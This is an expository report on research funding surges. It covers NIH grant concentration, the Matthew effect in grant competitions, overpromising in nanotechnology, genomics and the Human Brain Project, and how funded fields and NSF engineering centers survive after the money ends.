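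Katz and Matter (2017), in *On the Biomedical Elite*, note that the Gini coefficient is very sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution but not sensitive enough to changes near the ends. They prefer the Palma ratio, which divides the share of the top 10 percent by the share of the bottom 40 percent. In the example, the Palma ratio stays at 1.25. Whether a surge made funding more unequal can therefore depend on the measure used.

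### NIH funding before, during and after the doubling

The distribution of NIH grants resembled the example. Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021), in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, studied the years 1985 to 2020. Project grants make up nearly 80 percent of the research money NIH gives to outside scientists. The top 1 percent of investigators received 8 percent of project grant money in 1998 and nearly 10 percent in 2020. The increase was worth about $420 million a year to some 300 people, enough for about 800 average grants.

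The timing does not clearly show that the surge increased inequality. Inequality had been rising since the early 1990s, and it kept rising until 2006, three years after the rapid budget growth ended. It then leveled off, jumped after automatic federal budget cuts in 2013, and declined somewhat after 2017, when NIH's budget was growing steadily. After the 2013 cuts, the top 1 percent of scientists received a larger share of funding and the bottom half a smaller one. Poorly funded scientists seem to have done worse, relative to their colleagues, when money was scarce than during the surge.

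Over the longer run, growth in NIH funding paid mostly for more investigators, whose number rose from about 19,200 in 1995 to 34,900 in 2020. After inflation, median funding rose only from $4.5 million to $4.8 million for the top 1 percent of investigators and stayed at about $0.4 million for everyone else. But the proportion of investigators with three or more project grants grew from about 4 percent to 11 percent.

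The best-funded researchers also tend to stay that way. Katz and Matter examined nearly 90,000 investigators who received NIH money between 1985 and 2015. Those whose first funding put them in the top 10 percent spent, on average, 58 percent of their first eight years in that group, compared with 27 percent in a simulation that handed out grants of the same sizes and lengths at random.

This shows that an elite persists, but not that NIH favors it unfairly, because all scientists in the simulation are interchangeable. A scientist who runs clinical trials needs large grants year after year, so would often remain near the top even under a fair system. Half of the top 1 percent in Lauer and Roychowdhury's 2020 data had medical degrees, compared with a quarter of other investigators.

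The leading institutions were just as stable. The Scientist's *NIH Extramural Funding* reported that ten institutions held 19 percent of NIH's external awards in 1987, and that only one of the top ten from 1978 had dropped out. McCook's *The Inequality of Science* reported that ten institutions received close to one in five dollars in 2004, after the doubling. This was nearly the same share of a much larger budget.

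NIH funding for neurosurgery departments doubled after inflation between 2015 and 2023 without becoming more concentrated. It grew about 9 percent a year, compared with 12 percent for NIH as a whole during the earlier doubling of the agency's budget. Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft (2026), in *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025*, found that the Gini coefficient among departments stayed between 0.54 and 0.58. The share of the ten largest recipients moved between 54 and 61 percent with no trend. Large program and center grants fell from 10.8 to 5.4 percent of the money by 2025, which may partly explain why concentration did not rise.

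Germany's Excellence Initiative, which gave extra research money to selected universities, was closer to a targeted surge. *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”* (2025) describes studies whose results contradicted critics' warning that the initiative would concentrate grant funding. Most of the winning universities already held leading or average positions, and few universities moved up or down afterward.

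### The shift toward older grant winners

Freeman and Van Reenen report that scientists aged 35 and under received 22 percent of R01 grants in 1980 and 3 percent in 2005, while the share going to scientists aged 45 and over rose from 22 to 77 percent. The aging of the scientific workforce explains only part of the change. After adjusting for the ages of biologists with doctorates, they found that a young scientist's odds of winning a grant, relative to those of someone 45 or older, had fallen more than tenfold. The average new recipient was 35 in 1970 and almost 43 in 2005.

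They attribute the shift to a long-term change in how biomedical research is organized, with older investigators better placed to win grants and younger scientists working as postdocs in their laboratories, rather than to the doubling. In their yearly figures, the share of R01 and equivalent awards going to first-time winners fell from 37 percent in 1980 to 24 percent in 1998 and 23 percent in 2003. This supports their explanation, since most of the decline came before the surge. The surge did not reverse it.

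Freeman and Van Reenen criticize NIH for not using the extra money to improve young scientists' prospects. They argue that a funder should prefer the younger of two equally good applicants. A research project produces findings for everyone but also teaches the researcher, and a younger researcher has more years left to use what they learn.

The share of investigators with NIH project grants who were under 46 fell from 46 percent in 1995 to 30 percent in 2020, but it was stable from 2017, when NIH began directing money to early-career scientists.

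### Why established groups may have an advantage

A surge often requires scientists to write proposals quickly. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which a single proposal took about 25 to 50 days of work. If a call closes in two months, a large laboratory can divide that work among several experienced people, but a new professor with courses to teach may not have time to apply.

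Reviewers also expect preliminary data, early results suggesting that the project will work. An established laboratory can often produce these with money or equipment from an existing grant, while a newcomer may need a grant to produce the data that reviewers expect before awarding one. Schweiger and colleagues describe a theoretical study suggesting that this requirement also leads reviewers to favor safer ideas.

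Large center grants, such as those for the national quantum centers, go to institutions that already have many researchers and administrators. In Katz and Matter's data for 2010, the top 10 percent of investigators held 40 percent of all NIH research funding, but only 30 percent of the money in the grant series meant mainly for individual laboratories. Inequality had also risen faster when they counted every type of research grant. A funder that spends a surge on centers should therefore expect more concentration than one that spends it on R01s. (The Human Genome Project eventually consolidated most of its sequencing in a few large centers.)

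Reputation also affects who gets funded. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes National Science Foundation experiments in which reviewers ranked proposals very differently when applicants' names were removed. In Canada, men's applications succeeded more often than women's (13.9 percent versus 9.2 percent) when reviewers focused on the scientist, but not when they focused on the proposed research. Reviewers may rely on reputation even more in a field too new to have much of a record.

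All these advantages also exist in ordinary years, so they are less useful for explaining why a surge would increase established groups' lead than for explaining why those groups do well in general. During the NIH doubling, the bottom half gained share despite them.

Funding can also become more concentrated without a surge. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, while new grants fell by about 20 percent and the success rate dropped from 26 to 19 percent. It describes this as part of a shift toward fewer, larger projects at the best-equipped institutions. That may be right, but new grants could also fall if the agency paid for more years of each grant in advance, because the same budget would then cover fewer awards.

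### Whether past success itself brings money

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" in 1968 for the tendency of recognition to go to scientists who already have it. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who have. The effect is hard to test in grant funding, because a scientist who wins repeatedly may simply be better than the others.

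*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) avoided this problem by using records from a Dutch program that gave recent PhDs grants of up to €250,000. The program funded every applicant above a cutoff score and none below it, so the researchers could compare applicants who just made the cutoff with those who just missed it, as Jacob and Lefgren had done for NIH grants.

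Over the next eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 percent versus 19 percent). But they did not go on to publish more or be cited more, so better research does not seem to explain their later success.

The narrow losers won fewer mid-career grants partly because fewer of them applied. Among the narrow winners, 59 percent later applied for a mid-career grant and 26 percent won one, compared with 40 percent and 10 percent of the narrow losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate per applicant, about 15 percent would have won. By this rough calculation, the difference in applying accounts for about a third of the gap. The rest could come from reviewers who were impressed by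 the first grant, or from the time and resources it gave winners to prepare a stronger proposal.

The Dutch result seems to be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 percent of early winners and 15 percent of early losers later won a grant from the same funder. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, so most of the overall gap reflected differences between the applicants. The remaining effect arose mainly because winners applied again more often, and reviewers did not give them higher scores.

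Past success helps scientists win more money, though often only a little more, and some of that advantage exists because rejection discourages the others. If a surge makes many awards in its first year or two, scientists who narrowly miss them may stop applying just when the funder is trying to enlarge the field. The funder could reduce this loss at little expense by telling them how close they came.

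### Whether concentration is harmful

Critics of concentration argue that an extra dollar does less for a rich laboratory than for a poor one. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared Canadian researchers' grants with the impact of their papers. Researchers with more money had more impact, but funding accounted for at most 28 percent of the differences in impact. Impact also generally rose more slowly than funding, so large grants produced less impact per dollar. They cite an earlier finding by Berg that the productivity of NIH researchers leveled off above about $700,000 a year in funding. The median investigator in NIH's top 1 percent receives almost seven times that.

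These comparisons probably exaggerate the waste. A clinical trial can cost millions of dollars and produce one important paper, so it looks inefficient next to a laboratory that publishes often and cheaply. Rankings can also reverse depending on which output is measured. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, per dollar, NIH's grants to outside institutions produced more papers and citations than its own laboratories did, but its laboratories produced more research that influenced later clinical work.

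The argument for giving the best scientists the most money depends on whether reviewers can identify them. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an analysis of NIH grants in which review scores distinguished the top 2 percent of proposals but hardly predicted success among those ranked between the top 2 and top 20 percent. Funding cutoffs usually fall in that range. If reviewers can't tell these proposals apart, they have little reason to give one applicant a third grant before another gets a first.

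In 2017 NIH considered a rule along these lines. It would have assigned points to each type of grant (7 for an R01) and limited each investigator to 21 points, the equivalent of three R01s. Many scientists objected, and NIH dropped the plan.

The case for concentrating funding is much stronger when research depends on expensive equipment. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost 4.3 billion Swiss francs to build and costs roughly $1 billion a year to run, according to *Below the Surface* (2026). If governments had divided that money evenly among physicists, none of them would have had a collider. Bol and colleagues therefore suggest giving smaller grants to more people mainly in fields where materials and infrastructure are cheap.

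Measures of concentration count money toward the laboratory that receives it, even if other laboratories share the equipment it buys. If the large laboratory in the example spent $3 million of its new money on a microscope that all ten laboratories could use, its share of the funding would still rise to 25 percent. But shared equipment probably explains little of the gain by NIH's top 1 percent, because Lauer and Roychowdhury's figures exclude the agency's specialized center grants.

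## Promises made to win funding and their later cost

Advocates usually persuade a government or foundation to fund a surge of research by forecasting what it will achieve. The evidence is mixed on whether exaggerated forecasts lead to a backlash that hurts the whole field, as people often warn. Nanotechnology and human genomics kept large public budgets after falling short of their most famous forecasts. Scientists did revolt against the European Human Brain Project, but they did so years before its deadline and objected at least as much to its management as to its promises.

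### When a forecast is an overpromise

Overpromising means making a forecast stronger than the available evidence supports. If ten teams each forecast a 70 percent chance of success and have good evidence for it, about three will fail even though none of them overpromised. A team that announces it will succeed when its evidence supports only a 10 percent chance has overpromised, even if the project succeeds.

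To tell the difference, we need to know what the forecasters knew at the time. Memories are unreliable because, as Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations*, people tend to redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened. Documents from the time are better, especially if they record insiders' doubts.

### How promises bring in money before there are results

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the present more than whether they come true (e.g. Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). Brown and Michael summarize Harro van Lente's view that a technological promise works like an unwritten contract. It attracts attention, guides people's work and helps them justify spending money. Van Lente and Arie Rip add that once funders accept a promise, scientists have to work toward it, as the Dutch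 nanotechnology consortium did.

A promise can therefore help make itself true. If a ministry believes that a new material will transform batteries, it may pay for laboratories that would not otherwise exist, and those laboratories may improve batteries. This is why a bold forecast can be useful even when the evidence for it is weak.

Promises are also easier to believe when they come from a field that already has products. Jones argues that this happened within nanotechnology. Chip makers had already learned to work at tiny scales, while molecular electronics, which tries to build circuits from single molecules, had mostly promises. Its association with successful fields made those promises more credible and gave the successful fields some glamour.

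According to Jones, researchers in molecular electronics had long overpromised, and the field went through repeated waves of excitement and disillusionment. In 1992 the physicist John Hopfield complained of the field's "excess of imagination" and "deficiency of accomplishment." Its reputation for exaggeration did not stop it from becoming an influential part of nanotechnology a few years later.

### The trillion-dollar nanotechnology market

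Jones writes that the most compelling promise for businesses and policymakers was that nanotechnology would become a "trillion dollar industry." The best-known forecast came from the National Science Foundation, which in 2001 expected worldwide production in industries using nanotechnology to exceed $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years.

The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025), a review for Congress, puts the combined revenue of private nanotechnology companies from 2002 to 2022 at nearly $1 trillion, an average of about $48 billion a year. If this figure and the earlier forecast counted the same things, the industry would have needed 21 years to earn what was forecast for one.

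Figures for the size of the nanotechnology market probably differ in what they include. Suppose a $30,000 car has $50 worth of nanoparticles in its paint. An analyst could count the whole car, the paint or only the particles as nanotechnology. Counting whole products makes it much easier to reach a total of a trillion dollars, but people would have spent most of that money without nanotechnology. A total based on companies' revenue depends on which companies are included, and including a large chipmaker could change it considerably.

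The National Academies compared the revenue with about $40 billion of federal investment. This comparison favors the program because it uses revenue rather than profit and leaves out the companies' own costs and investors. *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (Physics Today, 2013) noted that it is also hard to separate advances due to the federal initiative from those that would have happened anyway.

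Whether the forecast was an overpromise depends partly on what it counted. It had some basis if it included a growing chip industry, but it was probably too confident as a prediction of new industries, because most of the products did not exist yet.

A backlash is hard to find in either case. By 2013 fewer researchers were packaging their ideas as "nano," according to Physics Today, but the federal government was still spending about $1.7 billion a year on its nanotechnology program. In 2025 the National Academies recommended that Congress renew the program, with more emphasis on shared equipment.

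Drexler was the promoter who suffered most visibly, and fear of his idea hurt him more than disappointment did. His idea of machines that build things atom by atom led to warnings that such machines might copy themselves and consume the living world. Jones says these fears gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to argue in public that Drexler's version of nanotechnology was impossible.

### The medical promises of the human genome

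On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome. He predicted that genome science would transform how doctors detect, prevent and treat nearly every human disease, and that they would increasingly be able to cure conditions such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer by targeting the genetic causes (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). Blair predicted a medical revolution more important than antibiotics, according to *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*.

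Craig Venter, whose company Celera had competed with the public project, said there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes." In his next sentence, he said that new treatments would require continued public investment. In March 2000, the White House's *The Human Genome Project* had also predicted a revolution in medicine while the administration was seeking more money for the project.

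The project's own goal was narrower, mainly to produce the sequence of three billion letters in human DNA (Ganguly, 2020, *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event*). It did that, so the medical forecasts were mostly about what other people would do with the sequence.

Ten years later, most of the promised cures had not arrived. In *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, Wade (2010) wrote that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in knowing where to look for the causes of common diseases. According to WBUR's *Promises, Promises* (2010), a summary of Wade's article, old methods such as asking about family history still predicted disease better than genetic tests.

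Progress on rare diseases was much better. MIT Technology Review's *A Decade of Genomics* reported that the number of single-gene defects known to cause disease rose from 100 to nearly 3,000. Francis Collins, who had led the public project, concluded in 2010 that the revolution had not yet come, though doctors had a few powerful new cancer drugs and predictive tests for a dozen conditions. In 2019, almost twenty years after the announcement, *Evidence-Based Genetic Education of Non-Genetic-Expert Physicians*, which cites his verdict, still described the effects on health care as "modest".

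Clinton had some evidence for his forecast, citing drugs already in clinical trials that targeted the faulty genes in some leukemias and breast cancers. But success against a few cancers was weak support for a forecast about nearly every disease, so this part of the promise was too strong. Some of the later disappointment was an honest surprise. MIT Technology Review's *The Human Genome, a Decade Later* (2010) describes Wade's argument that the genome was more complex than many scientists had imagined. Venter's claim about cancer is harder to judge because he spoke of a "potential," which later events can hardly disprove.

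The exaggeration does not seem to have hurt the promoters much. Collins became director of NIH in 2009, and the agency's genome institute still receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to Fortune's *The Great DNA Letdown* (2010), thousands of scientists and hundreds of companies were still working on genetics at the time. Patients who had expected a cure soon may have suffered most, but none of these assessments measured that.

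### The Human Brain Project

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference that he would simulate the human brain on a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said (*The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, 2019). The European Commission then held a competition for "flagship" research programs that would each receive about €1 billion over a decade. In January 2013 it chose Markram's Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

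The project's formal documents were more cautious than Markram's speech. The Human Brain Project's *HBP Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports that in 2012 its members said the project should lay the technical foundations for a new kind of computer-based brain research. But the simulation made the project famous. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, says most participants were convinced from the start that a full digital brain was unlikely within ten years. He adds that delivering what the project had promised was probably "not mandatory" in most minds.

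Frégnac took part in the project's first phase and wrote this a decade later, so hindsight may have affected his memory. But he had said something similar much earlier, in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014). There, he and Laurent admitted that they and other neuroscientists had joined despite disagreeing with some of the promises used to sell the project. They also pointed out that nobody had a detailed map of the brain's connections to guide such a simulation. This is the clearest overpromise of the three cases, even if Markram sincerely believed he could succeed.

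Researchers revolted in 2014, less than a year after work began. Markram and the two other members of the executive committee decided to cut most of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which neuroscientists published on July 7, said that the project was "not on course" and criticized its narrow approach and its management. The signers threatened to boycott the partner projects, which were supposed to provide about half the funding, if the Commission did not respond adequately. They wanted the money to go to investigator-initiated grants instead. By early September the letter had more than 750 signatures.

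The promises contributed to the revolt, though not through missed deadlines, since a ten-year promise could not have failed by then. Zach Mainen, one of the protesters, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project had no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works, contrary to how its leaders had sold it. Many neuroscientists had joined to work on the brain and found that the project was mostly about computing.

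A mediation committee told the project to set concrete, achievable goals, bring back research on cognition and describe its mission accurately. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-person executive committee with a larger group, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Scientific leadership later moved from Markram's university in Lausanne to a research center in Jülich, Germany.

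The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole brain. By then its own scientists had written that a full replica was "neither achievable" nor clearly useful, as Frégnac notes. They had produced more than 3,000 publications, a detailed atlas of the brain and a shared computing platform called EBRAINS.

The final evaluation was favorable. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an independent review for the Commission, found that the project had exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets. But these targets measured things like how many institutions used EBRAINS, not progress toward Markram's simulation. Frégnac found the results disappointing for the money, and he argues that nobody could measure progress consistently because the goals and reviewers changed.

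### Who paid for the Human Brain Project's promises

Markram, the main promoter, lost his leadership role. The 18 laboratories also suffered, although they had not made the promise. Some of the harm fell on junior researchers too. Frégnac reports that after the mediation, distrust led to closer monitoring of each postdoc's output. Their contracts were also shorter, on average, than under ordinary grants, though he blames this partly on employment rules in countries such as France.

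The project received €607 million instead of the expected €1 billion. The European Union contributed €406 million, close to the €430 million or so that Frégnac and Laurent say it had planned to give the core project. Most of the shortfall was in money from other sources. The boycott may be part of the reason, but that money had never been certain.

The dispute also led to what Pipa and colleagues describe as a "partial polarization in the field," which continued after the reorganization. Still, the Commission gave EBRAINS another €38 million in 2024, which suggests it had not given up on the field.

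Scientists outside the project feared that it would take money from basic research. They may have been right, but it is hard to say how much they lost, because the Commission might otherwise have spent the money on another flagship. Neuroscientists in other countries may even have gained. Frégnac and Laurent believe that the apparent size of Europe's investment encouraged the United States and China to start similar programs.

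The graphene project won the same competition and caused little controversy. It delivered 60 to 70 percent of the specific applications it had promised, according to the final report that Frégnac cites. Its goals were more concrete than simulating a brain, and all its subproject leaders sat on the executive board. Either difference could explain why it avoided a revolt, so the comparison doesn't show that Markram's promise caused the revolt against his project.

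### Whether exaggeration lowers trust

Brown and Michael write that failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged the reputations of professions, institutions and industries. Their own evidence comes from interviews, focus groups and older documents about transplanting animal organs into people. Such evidence can show how people remember broken promises, but not how much trust people lose when a promise is broken.

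Polls can also mislead, because people may view a project negatively before its promises have had time to fail. On the day of the genome announcement, Venter cited a CNN-Time poll in which 46 percent of Americans expected the project's impact to be negative. Disappointment with the medical promises cannot explain that result so early. Venter worried about genetic discrimination, and promising great power over disease may have made such fears worse.

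An experiment could separate the effect of exaggerated promises from the effect of disappointing results. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a cautious or a bold forecast for the same project, then tell everyone the same modest result. If those who read the bold forecast were less willing to fund the field again, exaggeration would be the likely reason.

### The proposals that nobody funded

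Even a clear backlash would not prove that scientists should have promised less. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist who was not part of the Human Brain Project, told Scientific American that the project might never have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal." Modest proposals that lose a competition rarely leave a public record, so studies of funded projects don't capture the funding scientists lose by promising less.

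Suppose a funder receives 20 restrained proposals and 20 bold ones of equal scientific quality:

| | Restrained | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 20 | 20 |
| Funded | 2 | 8 |
| Funded, then hit by a backlash | 0 | 4 |
| Funded with no backlash | 2 | 4 |

A bold proposal was twice as likely as a restrained one to get funded and avoid a backlash. Someone who studied only the funded projects would miss this, because half the bold ones ended badly and none of the restrained ones did. The temptation to exaggerate is even greater if the whole field shares the damage, because the scientist who exaggerates gets the grant and bears only part of the damage.

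Collections of famous cases may exaggerate how often overpromising leads to trouble, because journalists write about spectacular failures such as the simulated brain, and few people remember the bold promises that projects kept.

Funders could learn more by comparing the claims in winning and losing proposals of similar quality. The European flagship competition had six finalists, and the Commission presumably still has the four losing proposals. Those four would be only a start, since any truly modest proposals had probably dropped out before the final.

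## What it means for a funded field to last

The Human Brain Project ended without simulating a brain, but it left behind a computing platform that still receives European funding. Whether the project lasted depends on whether the simulation or the platform is the measure. Nanotechnology is harder to judge. Scientists publish far more papers about it than they did in 2010, when its American budget first peaked, and many sciences now use its methods. But it never became a separate discipline, and some of its shared equipment is wearing out.

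### Four things that can survive

A field's label survives if people still use it. Its community survives if scientists keep working on the same problems and new people join them. Its methods and equipment survive if anyone still uses them, including people who have never heard of the program that paid for them. Its institutions are the journals, degree programs and permanent jobs dedicated to the field.

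A field's label, community, methods, and institutions can each survive without the others. A colloid chemist who applied to a nanotechnology program in 2002 might, by 2020, be studying batteries with a microscope that the program bought and publishing in chemistry journals without the word "nano." She no longer uses the label and has perhaps left the community, but she still uses the methods. Her university might keep a nanotechnology institute open after most of its members have returned to their old subjects.

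A field's name can fall out of use because the field failed or because its methods became widely used. Biologists who use microscopes rarely call themselves microscopists, and sequencing DNA no longer makes someone a genome scientist.

### Measures of survival and their errors

The easiest measure is the number of papers or scientists using the field's vocabulary. After a surge this is unreliable, because relabeling inflates the starting count. Suppose 1,000 scientists use a label when funding is at its highest, but 400 of them have changed only how they describe their work:

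| | At the peak | Five years after the money ends |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists whose research the money changed | 600 | 500 |
| Scientists who changed only the description | 400 | 100 |
| Total using the label | 1,000 | 600 |

The field seems to have lost 40 percent of its people, but only 17 percent of those whose research changed have left. If the 300 relabelers who dropped the field's name then adopt the name of the next well-funded field, that field will seem to be growing quickly. Counting labels can also overstate how many people stayed, since scientists may keep a label because it takes no effort.

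Another approach is to follow individual authors. Retention is the share of a field's authors who still publish in it some years later, and entry is the share of current authors who are new. A field with low retention can last for decades if enough students join. Some people who leave take the field's methods with them, as when a graduate stops publishing to work for a chip company. Most postdocs eventually leave any field, so a retention rate is hard to interpret without another field's rate for comparison. Analysts also usually need keywords to decide which authors belonged to the field.

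A field with many funders is less likely to collapse when one loses interest. A common way to measure this is

effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of each funder's squared share of the money)

The effective number of funders equals 4 if four funders pay equal amounts. Agency figures from the National Science and Technology Council give about 4.2 for American nanotechnology in 2025. The White House's request for 2026 gives 4.0, although it would cut NSF's nanotechnology spending by two-thirds and NIH's by 40 percent. The measure doesn't account for the agencies' shared dependence on the same president and Congress.

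Permanent posts and degree programs are harder to create by relabeling existing work, because a university has to commit its own money to them. But counting them misses people who work on the subject in older departments, and may include a professor of nanotechnology who now studies something else.

None of these measures shows that the surge caused what survived. To show that, we would need to compare the funded field with a similar one that had no surge. If papers triple in the funded field and double in the other, only the difference could be due to the surge. Nanotechnology is especially hard to test this way because so many neighboring fields adopted the "nanotechnology" label.

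### Counting nanotechnology papers

In *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies* (2019), Wang, Porter and colleagues revised a search method that their group, which includes Jan Youtie and Philip Shapira, had been developing since 2008. The method collects papers containing words that begin with "nano" and removes false matches such as "Nanook of the North." It then adds papers with terms such as "graphene" or "quantum dot," and all papers in journals that Web of Science classifies as nanotechnology.

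The search found 2.2 million papers from 1991 to 2017. About a third of the initial results had no word beginning with "nano," so a search for that prefix alone would have missed them.

Deciding which terms to include took considerable judgment. Porter, who had tracked the field for years but was not a nanotechnology researcher, made most of the decisions by reading samples of 20 abstracts. He rejected "atomic layer deposition," a way to grow very thin films, because only 2 of the 20 papers seemed relevant. "Plasmon," which refers to waves of electrons in a metal, scored 13.5 out of 20 for relevance even after the group restricted it to papers that also used words such as "film." At that rate, about 20,000 of the 62,000 plasmon papers would not belong, though a sample of 20 is too small to be sure.

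Wang and colleagues found that publications did not decline as American funding fell after 2010. Their search found about 98,000 papers from 2007 and 216,000 from 2017. Some of this growth is artificial, because the database added journals and the group took its new search terms from papers published in 2015–17, which favors recent years. But the new terms made only a modest difference. A larger problem is that much of the growth happened in China, India, Iran and other countries with their own funding. The number of papers with American authors grew by 59 percent, about half as fast as the total.

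The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) corrects for the general growth of science by measuring the share of all papers that use a word beginning with "nano." That share is still rising, though more slowly than in the years after Congress wrote the program into law in 2003.

Milojević (2012), in *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, found that only about 5 percent of nanotechnology papers from 2000 to 2004 appeared in journals devoted mainly to the field. Condensed matter and applied physics journals alone published 16 percent. She also found that terms such as "carbon nanotube" took about a decade to spread from a few disciplines to most of them.

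Wang and colleagues put the share in nanotechnology journals at 28 percent in 2007. That figure isn't directly comparable with Milojević's 5 percent, because Milojević assigned each journal to one discipline, while Wang and colleagues counted a journal as nanotechnology even if the database also listed it under physics or chemistry. By their measure, the share fell to 24 percent in 2012 and 21 percent in 2017, although the category had grown from 27 core journals in 2005 to 92. The number of papers grew faster in other journals, as we would expect if the methods were spreading.

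### What the budget total measures

The nanotechnology total is the sum of the amounts agencies report, so it can change even if the research does not. The 2010 figure below comes from the Congressional Research Service, the 2016 and 2017 figures from JD Supra's *NNI Publishes Supplement to President’s 2018 Budget Request* and a later JD Supra article, the 2022 figure from the National Academies, and the rest from the National Science and Technology Council.

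| Fiscal year | Total | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1.91 billion | First peak |
| 2016 | $1.56 billion | Agencies had estimated $1.43 billion |
| 2017 | $1.55 billion | Agencies had estimated $1.47 billion |
| 2022 | $2.17 billion | Excludes a $350 million supplement |
| 2024 | $2.25 billion | Includes NASA work not counted before |
| 2025 | $2.12 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $1.45 billion | White House request |

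Before adjusting for inflation, the 2024 total was about 18 percent above the 2010 peak, but consumer prices rose by more than that over the same period. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the total fell 25 percent from 2010 to 2016, but it used an estimate for 2016. The actual figure gives a fall of about 18 percent.

Agencies underestimated their nanotechnology spending because more of the money was coming from their general research programs. Suppose an agency closes a $20 million nanotechnology program and moves the money into materials science, so its nanotechnology forecast drops by $20 million. If the same scientists win $18 million from the materials program for the same experiments, the final total drops by only $2 million. According to JD Supra, nanotechnology proposals did unusually well in these general programs. This is good evidence that the field lasted, because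 the scientists were competing for money not reserved for them.

Other changes in reported spending have more to do with how it is counted. NASA reported $11.6 million for nanotechnology in 2022 and $80.1 million in 2024, after it began including its science directorate. A federal agency that develops medical countermeasures made supplemental investments of $2.9 billion in 2020, presumably for COVID vaccines and treatments. That is more than all agencies combined reported in 2010, and officials leave it off their chart of the program's history. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's supplement to the 2025 budget put NIH's spending at over $900 million a year, while the next supplement gave $765 million for 2024. The gap is larger than NASA's total nanotechnology spending that year, though some of it may be the difference between a forecast and actual spending.

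The 2026 request for nanotechnology was nearly a third below the 2025 estimate, but actual spending may differ. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress largely preserved core research funding when it finished the 2026 budget in January. CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026), from an association of graduate schools, shows a somewhat larger budget for NIH, the biggest funder of nanotechnology, than in 2025. The final nanotechnology total will depend on which research proposals the agencies fund and how they classify them.

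### The cost of keeping shared equipment

The surge paid for equipment that many laboratories can use. NSF supports a network of 16 university sites, and the Department of Energy runs five nanoscale research centers. Thousands of researchers from universities and companies use such facilities every year, but the National Academies found that the equipment is aging and that many sites struggle to maintain it.

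The National Academies estimate that upkeep costs 10 to 20 percent of an instrument's purchase price each year. Replacing it every ten years adds about another 10 percent. A $5 million microscope would need $1 million to $1.5 million a year. Facilities could charge users more, but this would drive away small companies and less wealthy colleges. Some instead save money by skipping service contracts and staff training, which leads to more breakdowns later.

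Agencies spend only about a tenth of their nanotechnology funding on infrastructure. That amount barely grew, from $245 million in 2022 to $251 million in 2024, even before adjusting for inflation.

It is unclear how much of the equipment is outdated. The review committee relied heavily on interviews, and its first recommendation was a national census of facilities, because no complete list exists. Several members were nanotechnology experts, who might be expected to favor more money for equipment. Still, instruments need upkeep even after their original grants end, and the committee found that facilities were paying for it with donations, endowments and money meant for new professors.

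### What happened to engineering centers after their awards

NSF's Engineering Research Centers provide a more direct test of survival because each center's award has an end date. NSF started the program in 1985 to get universities and companies to work together on many kinds of engineering problems. An award lasts about ten years and shrinks in the last two, after which the center is supposed to support itself.

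Williams and Lewis surveyed the directors of the 33 National Science Foundation (NSF) Engineering Research Centers that had completed their awards (*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, 2010). Of these, 27 (82 percent) still existed, but more than 80 percent had less money than before. NSF had typically paid a third to a half of a center's budget, between $1.4 million and just over $4 million a year. The median surviving center now had about $2 million a year from all sources. The average was higher, at $6 million, because a few centers had grown, one of them to $50 million.

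Among the centers that answered, 62 percent had fewer faculty, 57 percent fewer graduate students, and 70 percent fewer undergraduates. Two of the surviving centers were down to one or two professors. Companies replaced some of the lost money, but they preferred short, applied projects. A study in 2000 had suggested that strong industry support could make a center less likely to keep its original character. The ERC Association's *Life After NSF* lists the parts most at risk as basic research, outreach, support for undergraduates, and infrastructure, including staff.

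The 82 percent survival rate probably overstates how many centers last in the long run. In Williams and Lewis's list, only 8 of the 14 centers that NSF chose between 1985 and 1988 survived, though one of the other six had merged into a successor. All 19 later centers survived, but their awards had ended no more than nine years earlier. Age may not be the only reason for the difference, since many early centers spent their last years trying to win a second award, usually without success, instead of looking for other money.

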